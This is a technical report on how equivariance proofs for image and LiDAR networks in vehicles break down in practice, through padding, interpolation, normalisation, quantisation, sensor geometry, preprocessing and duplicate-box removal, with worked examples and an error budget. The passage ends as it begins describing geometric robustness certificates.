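A filter at the edge of an image needs values from outside it, and most networks supply zeros. If a filter adds up three neighbouring pixels in a row of ones, it returns 3 in the interior and 2 at either end. The 2 marks the border, and later layers can carry this information inwards, so the network's output can depend on where an object lies in the image. Equal padding on all four sides does not break equivariance to quarter turns, because the frame of zeros looks the same after each turn, but an extra row on only one side would break it. Even so, Edixhoven and colleagues found that padding strongly affected how well their networks handled unseen rotations, and they could not explain why.

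Circular padding fills in the missing values from the opposite edge of the image. The proof then holds exactly for cyclic shifts, in which whatever leaves the image on the left comes back on the right. A vehicle's camera never produces cyclic shifts, so the exact result does not cover the shifts in the images it records.

Rotations other than quarter turns require interpolation, and common interpolation rules are not group actions, because two steps in a row can give a different result from the single combined step. Shifting the wave 0, 1, 0, −1 by half a pixel with linear interpolation averages neighbouring values and gives 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5. A second half-pixel shift gives 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0, which has half the amplitude of the 1, 0, −1, 0 given by a direct one-pixel shift. Sinc interpolation, which reconstructs the smooth wave from all of its samples, avoids this as long as the signal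 contains no detail too fine for the grid.

When an engineer tests a network by rotating an image by 30 degrees, part of any change in the output may come from interpolation rather than the network. Edixhoven and colleagues found that the simplest interpolation rule, copying the nearest pixel, affected their accuracy figures, so they used bilinear interpolation. They also blackened everything outside a central circle in both training and test images, because the empty corners of a rotated image would otherwise have revealed the rotation.

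### Normalisation layers

Normalisation layers rescale features to keep training stable. They subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation and then apply a learned scale and offset. Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2025), in *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove exactly when these steps preserve equivariance:

- For whole-pixel shifts, the learned scale and offset must not vary with position in the image.
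- For arbitrary translations, the standard deviation must also be taken over all positions, not separately at each one.

The first condition is needed because a learned scale attached to a position does not move with the image. The second prevents another case of aliasing. Dividing by a standard deviation that varies across the image multiplies two varying signals, and the product can contain finer detail than either of them. The choice of mean doesn't matter, because subtraction creates no finer detail.

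They checked this on features that a trained ResNet-18 computed from 50,000 ImageNet images. The error below is a cosine distance, which is 0 if the two results point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.

| Layer | Standard deviation taken over | Learned scale varies with | Error, whole-pixel shifts | Error, any translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Batch and positions | Channel | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
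| Instance normalisation | Positions | No learned scale | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Layer normalisation, per position | Channels | Channel | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Layer normalisation, whole map | Channels and positions | Channel and position | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alias-free layer normalisation | Channels and positions | Channel | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The smallest values are rounding errors. The 0.50 comes from tests that partly used random scales and offsets, so a trained layer could have a smaller or larger error. The theorems are more useful than these averages because an engineer can check whether they apply by reading the network's configuration.

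### Transformers, and two ways to repair an image network

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. This is a convolution with stride 16, so patches line up exactly with other patch positions only when the image shifts by a multiple of 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one whole-pixel shift in 256. Most designs also add a code for each token's absolute position, and this code stays fixed when the content moves.

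One repair is adaptive polyphase sampling. A stride of 2 in both directions splits an image into four interleaved grids. An ordinary layer always keeps the same grid, while an adaptive layer keeps the one with the largest values. In the opening example, the two candidate grids hold 1, 1 and 0, 0. The adaptive layer keeps 1, 1 both before and after the shift, because the shift only changes which grid holds which values.

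Xu and colleagues extend a closely related rule from shifts to other groups, including rotations. Their layer also outputs which grid it chose, which a detector needs to place its boxes but a classifier can ignore. Their simple proof assumes that the largest value is unique. If two grids are almost tied, a little sensor noise can switch the choice, and the same kind of jump also occurs in canonicalisation. A half-pixel shift also gives every pixel a new interpolated value, so none of the four grids matches an earlier one.

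The other repair is meant to prevent aliasing throughout the network. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) start from XCiT, a transformer that already computes its tokens with several small convolutions. They filter out fine detail before each downsampling step, use alias-free activations and normalisation, replace zero padding with circular padding and drop the position codes.

Attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, needs a different argument. Standard attention compares pairs of tokens, while XCiT compares pairs of channels by multiplying their values at each position and adding up the products. Shifting both channels by the same whole number of pixels only reorders the terms, so the sum stays the same. Michaeli and Soudry prove that fractional shifts do not change it either. XCiT then uses these sums as weights to mix the channels, and because the weights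 stay fixed, the result shifts with the image.

They compared both repairs on ImageNet. "Unchanged" is the percentage of images whose predicted class stayed the same after a random cyclic shift. The last two columns give accuracy when an adversary picks the worst of 169 shifts for each image.

| Model | Accuracy | Unchanged, whole-pixel | Unchanged, half-pixel | Worst case, whole-pixel | Worst case, half-pixel |
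|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| Nano, polyphase | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| Small, polyphase | 81.3 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

The alias-free models clearly behave better overall, but the polyphase models have an advantage for a certificate because their 100 percent is proved for all whole-pixel cyclic shifts, while the alias-free models' 99.2 percent is a measurement. Polynomial activations would have given Michaeli and Soudry a proof for fractional shifts as well, but these activations reduced accuracy significantly, so they kept the standard activation function and accepted a small error.

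Even the proof would have covered only cyclic shifts with sinc interpolation. In tests with shifted crops and bilinear interpolation, which are closer to what a moving camera produces, the alias-free model was more robust than the other transformers but not perfectly stable. It also takes much longer to train, mainly because it repeatedly changes resolution. Training XCiT-Small took 69 hours in its original form, 98 with polyphase sampling and 487 in the alias-free version. All these figures are for image classification, and a detector has further stages that could reintroduce the errors.

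### Voxel grids

Many detectors sort LiDAR points, which have no grid of their own, into voxels. Suppose the voxels are 10 centimetres wide, and two points 20.04 and 20.08 metres ahead share one. If the scene moves 3 centimetres further away, the points are at 20.07 and 20.11 metres and fall into separate voxels, so the network receives a different occupancy pattern.

Only quarter turns and shifts by whole voxels map the grid onto itself. If the voxels are 10 centimetres wide and the network uses stride 2 three times, it can be exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 80 centimetres. A car moving at 10 metres per second with a LiDAR that scans ten times a second travels 1 metre between scans, which is not a multiple of 80 centimetres.

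Smaller voxels reduce the effect, but the result still jumps when a point crosses a voxel boundary, and a millimetre of noise can push a nearby point across. Spreading each point over neighbouring voxels with gradually changing weights makes the result continuous, but it still depends on the grid. Networks that work directly on points avoid the problem. Averaging over poses also avoids it, but only for the rotations included in the average.

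### Reduced-precision arithmetic

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the order of additions can change the result. In the common 32-bit format (FP32), 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000, but subtracting first gives 1. Rotating the input can change the order in which a network adds numbers, so an equivariant network usually has a tiny error. This is harmless unless a later step applies a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, an object that scores 0.50001 at one heading and 0.49999 at another is detected at the first but not the second.

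Vehicles and drones often run networks at lower precision to save time and energy. The 16-bit format BF16 stores only 7 bits after the leading 1, so storing raw coordinates in it rounds values near 20 metres to multiples of 12.5 centimetres.

Integer formats such as INT8, which has 256 possible values, round even more coarsely. Suppose the step size is 0.1. The vector (0.06, 0) rounds to (0.1, 0). Rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (0.042, 0.042), which rounds to (0, 0), so the feature is lost at that heading. Zhou, Xue and colleagues warn of this problem in *Quantized SO(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Efficient Molecular Property Prediction* (2026). In *Preserving Continuous Symmetry in Discrete Spaces* (2026), the same group explains why no choice of values can prevent it entirely. An exactly equivariant rounding rule would need a set of allowed directions that every rotation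 maps onto itself, and no finite set can meet that requirement.

Group convolution over quarter turns avoids this problem. A quarter turn only moves values between pixels and channels, so rounding each value before or after the turn gives the same result. But the four orientations must use the same step size, just as they must share a bias. Software that sets the step for each channel separately, based on upright images, can break the symmetry. Otherwise integer arithmetic helps, because the order of addition doesn't change an integer sum unless it overflows.

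The 2026 measurements of quantised rotation-equivariant networks come from chemistry and materials science. Zhou and colleagues quantised a network that predicts the forces on atoms and tested it on the molecule azobenzene. Rotating the molecule produced almost no equivariance error in FP32, but an average error of 5.23 meV/Å in plain INT8. Rounding the length and direction of each vector separately, and penalising equivariance error during training, reduced the average to 0.15 meV/Å. A simulation with the plain INT8 network became unstable within 100 picoseconds, while one with the modified network stayed stable for the full nanosecond.

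Zhou and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy of plain INT8 to broken symmetry, but judging by their own figures, this appears to explain only a small part of it. The force error rose from 21.2 to 102.4 meV/Å, and an average equivariance error of 5.23 cannot account for most of that increase of about 81. Most of the added error must therefore be about the same at every orientation. A quantised detector could likewise be nearly equivariant and still considerably less accurate than the network its developers validated.

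Equivariant layers can run on fast low-precision hardware and stay accurate. *Accelerating SO(2)-Equivariant Materials Models through Low-Precision Emulation* (Lu, Maeder and colleagues, 2026) splits each 32-bit number into two or more 8-bit pieces. The hardware multiplies the pieces exactly, and the software adds the products with the right weights. Two pieces keep 14 bits, compared with 7 for BF16, and the equivariant layers then stay within an error tolerance of 10⁻⁴. One of the paper's materials models trained 3.9 times faster than in FP32. Whether a LiDAR detector would speed up as much depends on how much of its time it spends on such multiplications.

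### Measuring what is left

After these repairs, engineers still need to measure how equivariant the finished network is. Shift consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same after a random shift, is easy to compute, but it hides rare failures and counts unchanged predictions as consistent even when they are wrong. The original XCiT-Nano keeps its prediction in 83.7 percent of cases, but its accuracy falls from 70.4 to 50.9 percent when an adversary can choose among 169 shifts.

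The worst case over a grid of transformations is closer to what is needed for a safety argument, but it covers only the transformations in the grid. The polyphase version of XCiT-Nano loses no accuracy on the whole-pixel grid but loses 5.5 points on the half-pixel grid. For rotations, a test at every whole degree has a 90 percent chance of missing a fault that spans 0.1 degrees at a random position. A finer grid lowers that chance but does not make it zero.

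Ruling out faults between tested angles requires a limit on how quickly the equivariance error can change with rotation. Suppose a detector is tested at every whole degree, and its error is proved to change by at most 0.2 metres per degree. Every angle is within half a degree of a tested one, so the error between two neighbouring tested angles can exceed the larger of their measured values by at most 0.1 metres. The test then bounds the error at every angle for the tested scan. A detector that sorts points into voxels in the ordinary way has no such limit, because its output can jump at a single angle.

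The Lie derivative measures the equivariance error for infinitesimal transformations. For rotation, the input is rotated by a small angle t and the network's output is rotated back, and the derivative is the rate at which the result changes with t at t = 0. This rate is zero for an exactly equivariant network. If a smooth network's rate is at most 0.1 metres per radian for every input, the error after a half turn is at most 0.1 × π, or about 0.31 metres. An average measured over some test images does not show that the limit holds for every input.

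Zhou and colleagues add that the Lie derivative misses errors from low-bit arithmetic. If a network rounds a score that should be invariant, the score stays constant over a range of angles and then jumps, so its derivative is zero at almost every angle. They therefore measure the error under finite random rotations, which detects jumps but only at the rotations drawn. If 1,000 independent pairs of scan and rotation all stay within tolerance, the formula used earlier for failure-free scenes gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.3 percent on the share of pairs that exceed it. The formula does not bound the size of the errors in those pairs.

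For a small finite group, tests can cover every transformation of a given scan. A scan has only three quarter-turned copies besides itself, so an engineer can check all of them and, with integer arithmetic, require the outputs to agree to the last bit. To cover untested scans, the engineer must check each layer of the deployed network to confirm that the sizes leave no pixels left over, that all orientations share their biases and step sizes, and that no learned parameter depends on position. This audit needs no test data, but it must be repeated whenever a software update changes the image size, the number format or a layer.

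## When a sensor or an object moves, does the data rotate or shift with it?

A proof of equivariance applies to a physical movement g only if the sensor data transform with the scene, so that s(g·w) = g·s(w) for the scene w and the sensor s. This holds almost exactly for an ideal camera or LiDAR that turns on the spot, although turning a camera usually distorts the image as well as rotating or shifting it. The condition generally fails when the sensor moves to a new position or an object turns in front of it, because different surfaces come into view.

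### A camera that only turns

The simplest case is a camera that rolls about its optical axis, the line along which it points. The image rotates by the same angle in the opposite direction about the principal point, where the optical axis meets the image. This point is rarely at the exact centre of the image. If it is 10 pixels from the centre and an engineer tests a network by rotating images about their centre, a half turn puts everything 20 pixels from where a real camera roll would put it.

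Yaw and pitch distort the image. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, describe the change as a homography, a mapping between two images that keeps straight lines straight:

H = K R K⁻¹.

R is the camera's rotation, and K is a matrix that contains the camera's focal length f and principal point. From right to left, K⁻¹ converts a pixel into a viewing direction, R turns that direction, and K converts it back into a pixel. The formula does not include the distance to the objects, so it holds for every scene.

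A point on the horizontal midline, u pixels from the principal point, has a viewing direction at an angle α to the optical axis, where tan α = u/f and f is the focal length in pixels. A yaw of 5 degrees moves the point to f·tan(α + 5°). With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the image centre moves by about 87 pixels, a point 500 pixels to one side moves outwards by about 114, and a point 500 pixels to the other side moves inwards by about 105. If those two side points were instead 300 pixels above the midline, they would end up about 315 and 289 pixels above it, respectively.

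The proof for convolutions covers shifts. Treating this yaw as a shift of 87 pixels misplaces the two outer points by about 27 and 17 pixels. Even a yaw of 1 degree leaves a mismatch of 4 to 5 pixels at those points.

A network could in principle be equivariant to these homographies instead, because applying two in sequence gives K R₁R₂ K⁻¹, which has the same form. But a flat image cannot show directions at right angles to the optical axis. In the example, the point 500 pixels to the side would move to infinity after a yaw of about 63 degrees. Networks that place their features on a sphere avoid this problem, because a rotation keeps every point on the sphere.

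No architecture can solve the problem of the picture's edges. If the picture is 1,000 pixels wide, the 5-degree yaw pushes a strip about 105 pixels wide out of view on one side, and an equally wide strip of new scenery enters on the other. The new strip cannot be computed from the old picture. Durand and colleagues fill it with black by default, which a real camera would not do.

Few vehicle cameras rotate exactly in place. If a car pivots about its rear axle and the camera sits 2 metres ahead of it, a 5-degree turn also moves the camera about 17 centimetres sideways. This adds about 17 pixels to the movement in the image of an object 10 metres away, but only 3 or 4 pixels for one at 50 metres.

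### A camera that changes place

When a camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift more in the image than distant ones, an effect called parallax. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves half a metre to the side, an object 10 metres away shifts 50 pixels in the image and one 50 metres away shifts 10 pixels.

Suppose a camera takes identical pictures of a real street and of a huge printed photograph of that street. After the camera moves half a metre, parallax makes the two new pictures differ. No rule can therefore compute the new picture from the old one alone, so g·x is undefined for this movement and no equivariance equation can be written for it.

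Flat scenes are an exception. For a plane that faces in direction n at distance d from the first camera position, Durand and colleagues use the homography

H = K(R − t nᵀ/d)K⁻¹,

where t describes the camera's change of place. Traffic signs, road markings and runways are flat enough for this formula, provided nothing stands in front of them. However, each plane has its own n and d, so one movement produces a different homography for every plane in the picture. Driving 5 metres towards a sign that is 20 metres away enlarges it by a factor of 1.33, while a sign 40 metres away grows by a factor of only 1.14.

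*DEVIANT* (Kumar, Brazil and colleagues, 2022) builds a camera-based 3D detector around this enlargement. It treats an object as a collection of small flat patches. If the camera moves straight ahead without turning, and a patch is roughly parallel to the image plane, the patch's image only changes scale. The detector therefore replaces ordinary convolutions with ones that are equivariant to scaling as well as to shifts. The flank of a car seen at a slant does not meet the parallel condition, and Kumar and colleagues emphasise that their network is not equivariant to arbitrary movements in space.

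They also tried converting the image to log-polar coordinates, in which scaling about the principal point becomes a shift. For example, enlarging the image by a factor of 1.33 shifts the converted image by ln 1.33, or about 0.29. In theory, ordinary convolutions then handle scaling exactly, but in practice converting the pixels lost detail, and the network was no longer equivariant to shifts of the original image. On moderately difficult cars in the KITTI data, average precision was 6.8 out of 100, compared with 15.5 for ordinary convolutions without the conversion.

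The general obstacle is that a camera captures only one side of an object. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a camera moves halfway around a car, from the front to the back, and no operation on the first image can produce the second. They cite a classic result that no general equivariants exist for 3D objects under projection, except for special classes such as planes.

The consequences are more serious when an object is hidden. If a pedestrian stands behind a parked van, the first picture contains no trace of the pedestrian. Even if a detector correctly reports everything visible in that picture, an equivariance proof gives no reason to expect it to find the pedestrian when the camera moves and reveals them.

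Even when nothing is hidden, movement can bias the output in a direction that depends on the detector's design. Kumar (2025), in *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection*, finds that changing the camera's height shifts the mean depth error in opposite directions for detectors that estimate depth directly and those that infer it from the ground. Averaging the two estimates helps because the errors partly cancel, but this relies on opposite biases rather than on a symmetry, so it gives no guarantee for a particular scene.

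### How a LiDAR samples a scene

LiDAR points have coordinates in space, so they avoid the distortions of a flat image. But after a movement, the laser usually hits different spots on the same surfaces. *Sensor Equivariance by LiDAR Projection Images* (Reichert, Hetzel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best commercial rotating sensors had 128 layers of beams and measured in 2,048 directions per revolution. Neighbouring directions are 0.18 degrees apart, or about 6 centimetres at 20 metres. If the sensor turns about its vertical axis by a whole number of these steps, the beams hit the same spots again. After any other turn, they miss the old spots by up to 3 centimetres at that distance.

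Pitch has a larger effect. A beam that points 5 degrees downwards from a height of 1.8 metres hits a flat road about 20.6 metres ahead. If the vehicle's nose dips by 2 degrees, the same beam hits the road at 14.7 metres. The road surface has rotated rigidly relative to the sensor, but the measured points have not, because the beam now hits a different part of the road.

A sensor records fewer points on an object that is farther away. With 128 layers spread over 45 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide receives about 450 points at 10 metres, 113 at 20 metres and 28 at 40 metres. A sensor with 32 layers would record only 7 points at 40 metres. If software shifts the recorded person from 10 to 40 metres, the cloud still has 450 points. A proof of translation equivariance covers this artificial cloud but not the 28-point cloud that the sensor would record at 40 metres.

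Reichert and colleagues therefore convert the scan into a range image, in which each pixel stands for a direction and stores the distance to the nearest point. A distant person then appears smaller instead of sparser, so the difficulty becomes one of scale. Another advantage is that the left and right edges of a 360-degree range image meet. When the sensor turns about its vertical axis, whatever leaves one side returns on the other, so circular padding is correct here, although it is wrong for an ordinary camera.

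To help a network cope with different sensors, Reichert and colleagues add a second image that gives each pixel's angle from the sensor's central axis. This image stays fixed when objects move, so it can break the network's equivariance to shifts. Training determines whether the network uses the extra information. The "sensor equivariance" in their title is therefore a consistency that the network is meant to learn, not one that the architecture guarantees.

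A scan also takes time. A LiDAR that turns ten times a second needs 0.1 seconds per sweep, during which a vehicle at 20 metres per second travels 2 metres. If the sweep starts and ends straight ahead, a wall in front of the vehicle appears to have a 2-metre step at that point. Software can use the vehicle's measured motion to correct the positions of points on stationary objects. For moving objects, it would also need their speeds. But the sensor scans the side of a car 20 metres away in less than 4 milliseconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second moves only about 7 centimetres.

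### An exactly equivariant calculation with a biased result

Scan matching shows how a change of view can affect the result even when the calculation is equivariant. It aligns two LiDAR scans to estimate how far a vehicle has moved between them. One family of algorithms sorts the points into voxels and compares the mean position of the points in each. The mean is exactly equivariant to rotations and translations, because moving all the points rigidly moves their mean in the same way.

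In *Characterizing Perspective Error in Voxel-Based Lidar Scan Matching*, Rife and McDermott (2024) calculate the error for a vehicle that drives past a round column of radius R. The LiDAR detects only the side facing it, so the mean of the points lies between 0.79R and R from the column's centre, towards the sensor. As the vehicle passes, the visible side moves around the column and the mean moves forward with the vehicle. Software that correctly treats the column as stationary therefore underestimates how far the vehicle has moved. Over the whole pass, the error in this voxel grows to about 1.5R, or 30 centimetres for a pole with a radius of 20 centimetres.

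The error depends on the shape of the object. For an outside corner with two walls of length R, it reaches about 0.7R along the direction of travel. Inside corners can have the opposite effect and make the vehicle appear to have moved too far. A flat wall causes little error, because all of it stays in view and only the spacing of the points changes. Driving directly towards a column causes less error than driving past it, because equal parts of the column disappear from view on both sides.

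Rife and McDermott assume densely spaced points and an object that lies entirely within one voxel, which they regard as the worst case. Halving the voxel width from 2R to R reduces the largest possible error from 2R to 1.41R, and halving the width again reduces the error to 0.71R. In a KITTI recording, the estimated position stayed within its predicted error bounds for 11 seconds, then drifted by another half metre as the car entered an intersection. Changes in perspective or distortion during the sweep may have caused the drift, but the analysis does not separate the two.

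An object detector's box should enclose the whole car, not just the visible points. The detector can learn how far the car extends behind its visible surface by training on partial views, so engineers have to test this ability on partial views too.

### Turning the data and turning the vehicle

Engineers often test equivariance by rotating a recorded scan in software. This tests the network well but leaves out most of what happens when a sensor or object physically turns.

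| | Recorded scan rotated in software | Vehicle turns, LiDAR on the axis | Another car turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible surfaces of that car | Same | Same | Different |
| Beam pattern | Rotates with the scene | Stays fixed to the vehicle | Stays fixed to the vehicle |
| Number of points on the car | Same | Nearly the same | Can change greatly |
| Measurement noise | Same | New | New |
| Parts of the scene hidden by the vehicle itself | Rotate with the scene | Stay fixed to the vehicle | Unchanged |

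The middle column assumes that the LiDAR sits exactly on the axis of the turn. If it sits 1.5 metres ahead of the axis, a turn of 30 degrees also moves it by about 78 centimetres, so nearby objects hide different parts of the background.

Software can simulate moving a LiDAR sensor more realistically than by shifting every point. In *Simulated LiDAR Repositioning*, Morin-Duchesne and Langer (2021) divide the view from the new position into narrow pyramids, one for each laser pulse, and keep only the nearest recorded point in each. This removes points that would be hidden from the new position and thins out areas that would be too dense. The method cannot add anything that the first scan missed. In their forest example, a tree seen from behind still consists of points from its front.

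The original scan must also be much finer than the simulated one. Morin-Duchesne and Langer validated their method on artificial scenes, using an original scan with at least ten times the angular resolution of the simulated one, and the simulated scans were more accurate close to the original position. A vehicle's own LiDAR doesn't have this extra resolution, so a developer who wants to test changes in position needs a detailed 3D model of the scene or several real recordings of it.

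To measure how well s(g·w) = g·s(w) holds for turns, an engineer could park the vehicle on a turntable in a static scene, record a scan, turn the vehicle by a known angle and record a second. Comparing the second scan with a rotated copy of the first gives the sensor's contribution to the error. Making the same comparison with the reported boxes gives the error of the whole pipeline. Repeating the first recording without turning the vehicle shows how much of the difference is ordinary noise.

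### What preprocessing preserves

Software corrects, trims and rearranges the data before they reach the network. The table lists the movements that each step preserves exactly under ideal conditions. Its entries come from this report's own geometric reasoning, not from measurements.

| Step | What survives | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens correction | Rolls about the principal point; the yaw and pitch homographies after perfect correction | Calibration errors, interpolation |
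| Rolling shutter | Changes between stationary poses | Movement while the camera reads out its rows |
| Demosaicing | Shifts by an even number of pixels | Odd shifts, most rotations |
| Block compression | Shifts by whole blocks, often 8 or 16 pixels | All other shifts |
| Resizing to one third | Shifts by multiples of 3 pixels | Other shifts; rotations too if width and height shrink unequally |
| Cropping | Rolls for a centred circular crop, quarter turns for a centred square one | Shifts that move objects across the edge |
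| Range limit | Turns about the vertical for a circular limit, quarter turns for a square one | Movements across the limit |
| Voxel grid | Shifts by whole voxels; quarter turns if the origin is suitable | Other shifts and turns |
| Three angular sectors | Turns of 120 and 240 degrees | Other turns |
| Calibration between sensors | All rigid movements, if calibration is exact | Errors in the assumed tilt |
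| Non-maximum suppression | Rotations and translations, for boxes with a heading | Axis-aligned boxes, tied scores |

Most camera lenses distort the image by an amount that depends only on the distance from the centre. Rolling the camera does not change this distance, so the distorted image still rotates as a whole. For yaw and pitch, the homography formula works only after the software has removed the distortion.

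A rolling shutter reads out the image row by row. If this takes 30 milliseconds while the camera yaws at 20 degrees per second, the camera turns 0.6 degrees between the first row and the last. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, vertical poles then lean by about 10 pixels from the top of the image to the bottom. The lean depends on how fast the camera is turning, not only on its position and orientation.

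Demosaicing reconstructs full colour from a sensor that measures only one colour at each pixel, usually in a repeating pattern of 2 by 2 pixels. Compression divides the picture into blocks and discards fine detail in each block separately. Shifting the scene by an odd number of pixels changes how it lines up with both the colour pattern and the blocks. Resizing has the same aliasing problem as strides inside the network.

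A chain of processing steps is guaranteed to preserve only the transformations that every step preserves. Demosaicing, compression in blocks of 8 pixels and resizing to one third together preserve shifts by multiples of 24 original pixels. If the network that follows has a total stride of 32, the shifts must be multiples of 96 original pixels.

For LiDAR, a fixed range limit can make an object appear or disappear. Suppose the software keeps only points within 50 metres of the sensor along each axis. A car at (45, 45) metres is inside this square. If the sensor turns 45 degrees so that the car is now at (0, 63.6) metres, the software deletes the car's points before the network runs.

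The position of the voxel grid matters too. If the voxels are 15 centimetres wide and the first one starts 40 metres to the left of the sensor, the sensor lies two thirds of the way across a voxel, so a quarter turn about the sensor does not map the grid onto itself. Placing the sensor at the corner of a voxel would fix this without any drawback.

In the pipeline of Darshan and colleagues, the three sectors map onto one another under turns of 120 and 240 degrees, while a square voxel grid maps onto itself under quarter turns. If all the sectors share one grid, only a full turn preserves both the sector layout and the grid. If the software first rotates each sector to a standard direction, the pipeline keeps its symmetry under 120-degree turns.

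Neighbouring sectors overlap by 30 degrees, so the overlap solves the problem of divided objects only for those that span at most 30 degrees of the view. Seen from the side, a 12-metre bus spans more than that when it is closer than about 22 metres, and a 4.5-metre car does when it is closer than about 8 metres. In dense traffic, the nearest vehicles may therefore be whole in one sector at some headings and cut at others.

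Darshan and colleagues also use 5-centimetre voxels up to 20 metres from the sensor and 10-centimetre voxels beyond that. The boundary is a circle around the sensor, so turning the sensor does not move an object across it, but a car that moves from 19 to 21 metres away is suddenly represented at half the resolution.

Their software scales the laser's intensity values separately for each scan, mapping the weakest return to 0 and the strongest to 255. Rotating a complete scan changes neither extreme, but a new object coming into view can. Suppose the weakest return is 0 and the strongest is 1,000, so a car with an intensity of 500 receives the value 128. If a reflective sign with an intensity of 4,000 then appears, the car's value drops to 32, although the car has not changed.

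Calibration records how each sensor is mounted on the vehicle. A yaw error of half a degree misplaces an object 40 metres away by about 35 centimetres at every heading. The effect of a tilt error changes with heading. Suppose a LiDAR is calibrated as level but leans forward by 1 degree. A point on the road 40 metres ahead then appears 70 centimetres too high. After the vehicle turns by 180 degrees, the same point is behind it and appears 70 centimetres too low. Rotating the first scan by 180 degrees therefore puts the point 1.4 metres higher than it appears in the second scan. When a network combines this LiDAR with a correctly calibrated camera, its two inputs no longer follow the same rotation.

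### Removing duplicate boxes

After the network has run, most detectors apply non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Kumar points out that most detectors use this step only after training, so the network never learns to compensate for its effects. A test of only the network's raw output will miss these effects.

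Rotating two boxes together doesn't change their overlap if the boxes can have any heading. Non-maximum suppression is then exactly equivariant, unless two boxes have equal scores and the software breaks the tie by their order in a list.

With axis-aligned boxes, the result can depend on the heading. Take two cars that are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, parked side by side with their centres 2.5 metres apart. When they point along the x-axis, their boxes do not touch. When they stand at 45 degrees, each box becomes a square with sides of almost 4.5 metres, and the squares share about 22 percent of the total area they cover. If the software discards one of two boxes when this overlap exceeds 20 percent, it reports both cars at the first heading and only one at the second, even if the network found both every time.

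Suppression can also amplify small differences. If two boxes for the same car have scores of 0.80 and 0.79 and their centres are half a metre apart, a slight change in the data can reverse their order and shift the car's reported position by half a metre.

### An error budget for the whole pipeline

We can combine these effects in a bound, using a derivation original to this report. Let S be the sensor, which turns a scene into data, let P be the preprocessing, and let f be the network with its postprocessing. Let ε_S, ε_P and ε_f be the worst-case equivariance errors of these three stages. For example, ε_S is the largest value of ‖S(g·w) − g·S(w)‖ over the scenes w and movements g in question.

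Later stages can amplify earlier errors. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Durand and colleagues use this property to bound pixel values. L_P and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the preprocessing and the network.

We start with the preprocessed data. The triangle inequality gives

‖P(S(g·w)) − g·P(S(w))‖ ≤ ‖P(S(g·w)) − P(g·S(w))‖ + ‖P(g·S(w)) − g·P(S(w))‖ ≤ L_P ε_S + ε_P.

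The first term is the sensor's error after preprocessing has amplified it, and the second is the error of the preprocessing itself. Repeating the argument for the network multiplies this sum by L_f and adds ε_f:

total error ≤ ε_f + L_f(ε_P + L_P ε_S).

The bound is useful in a favourable case. Suppose a vehicle turns on the spot and the new scan differs from a rotated copy of the old one only by noise, with ε_S = 0.2 metres as in the earlier example of 100 noisy points. Suppose also that the preprocessing only changes coordinates (ε_P = 0 and L_P = 1) and that the network is exactly equivariant, with L_f = 1.5. Then the reported centre of a car deviates from its rotated position by at most 0.3 metres.

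Occlusion makes ε_S far larger. If the vehicle instead drives a quarter circle around a parked car, the laser hits the car's side rather than its rear. With 200 points that each lie 2 metres from their rotated counterparts, ε_S is about 28 metres, and the same constants give a bound of 42 metres. The detector may well place the car correctly from both positions, but the bound cannot show this. If the two scans have different numbers of points, the engineer first needs a rule for comparing points that have no counterpart.

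Even without occlusion, the error bound can be too large to be useful. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers gives a simple bound on L_f. For 20 layers with a constant of 2 each, the product is about one million, which turns a sensor error of 0.2 metres into a bound of 200 kilometres. The true constant may be much smaller, because the layers rarely all amplify the same change by the maximum amount, but a smaller value must be proved before it is used. Ordinary voxelisation and non-maximum suppression have no finite constant, because their output can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the input.

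The budget can still show where further work would help. Replacing an approximately equivariant network with an exactly equivariant one reduces ε_f to zero, but the sensor and preprocessing terms stay the same unless L_f also changes. In the pipelines described here, moving a voxel origin or giving the boxes a heading may reduce the total more than a better proof for the network would.

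## How do equivariance guarantees compare with robustness certificates?

An equivariance proof covers every input, but it doesn't show that any particular output is correct. Most robustness certificates start from one recorded input that the network handles correctly and prove that the output stays correct under a limited range of changes, such as rotating the image by up to 30 degrees. Engineers have to repeat the proof for each input.

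A robustness certificate's limited range can be an advantage. A digit classifier should still recognise a 6 tilted by 30 degrees, but an upside-down 6 is a 9. A certificate can cover only rotations of up to 30 degrees. An equivariance proof that covers a 30-degree rotation must also cover a half turn, because any group containing the 30-degree rotation also contains six of them in a row.

### Bounding every pixel

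Tilting an image by every angle between −30 and 30 degrees produces infinitely many images. A verification program can't run the network on all of them, so it encloses them in a simpler set and proves the desired property for that set. DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues published in 2019, bounds the brightness of each pixel between two linear functions of the angle.

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) divides DeepG's method into three steps. These can be illustrated with a pixel whose brightness is 0.2 in the original image, 0.5 after a rotation of 1 degree and 0.6 after 2 degrees.

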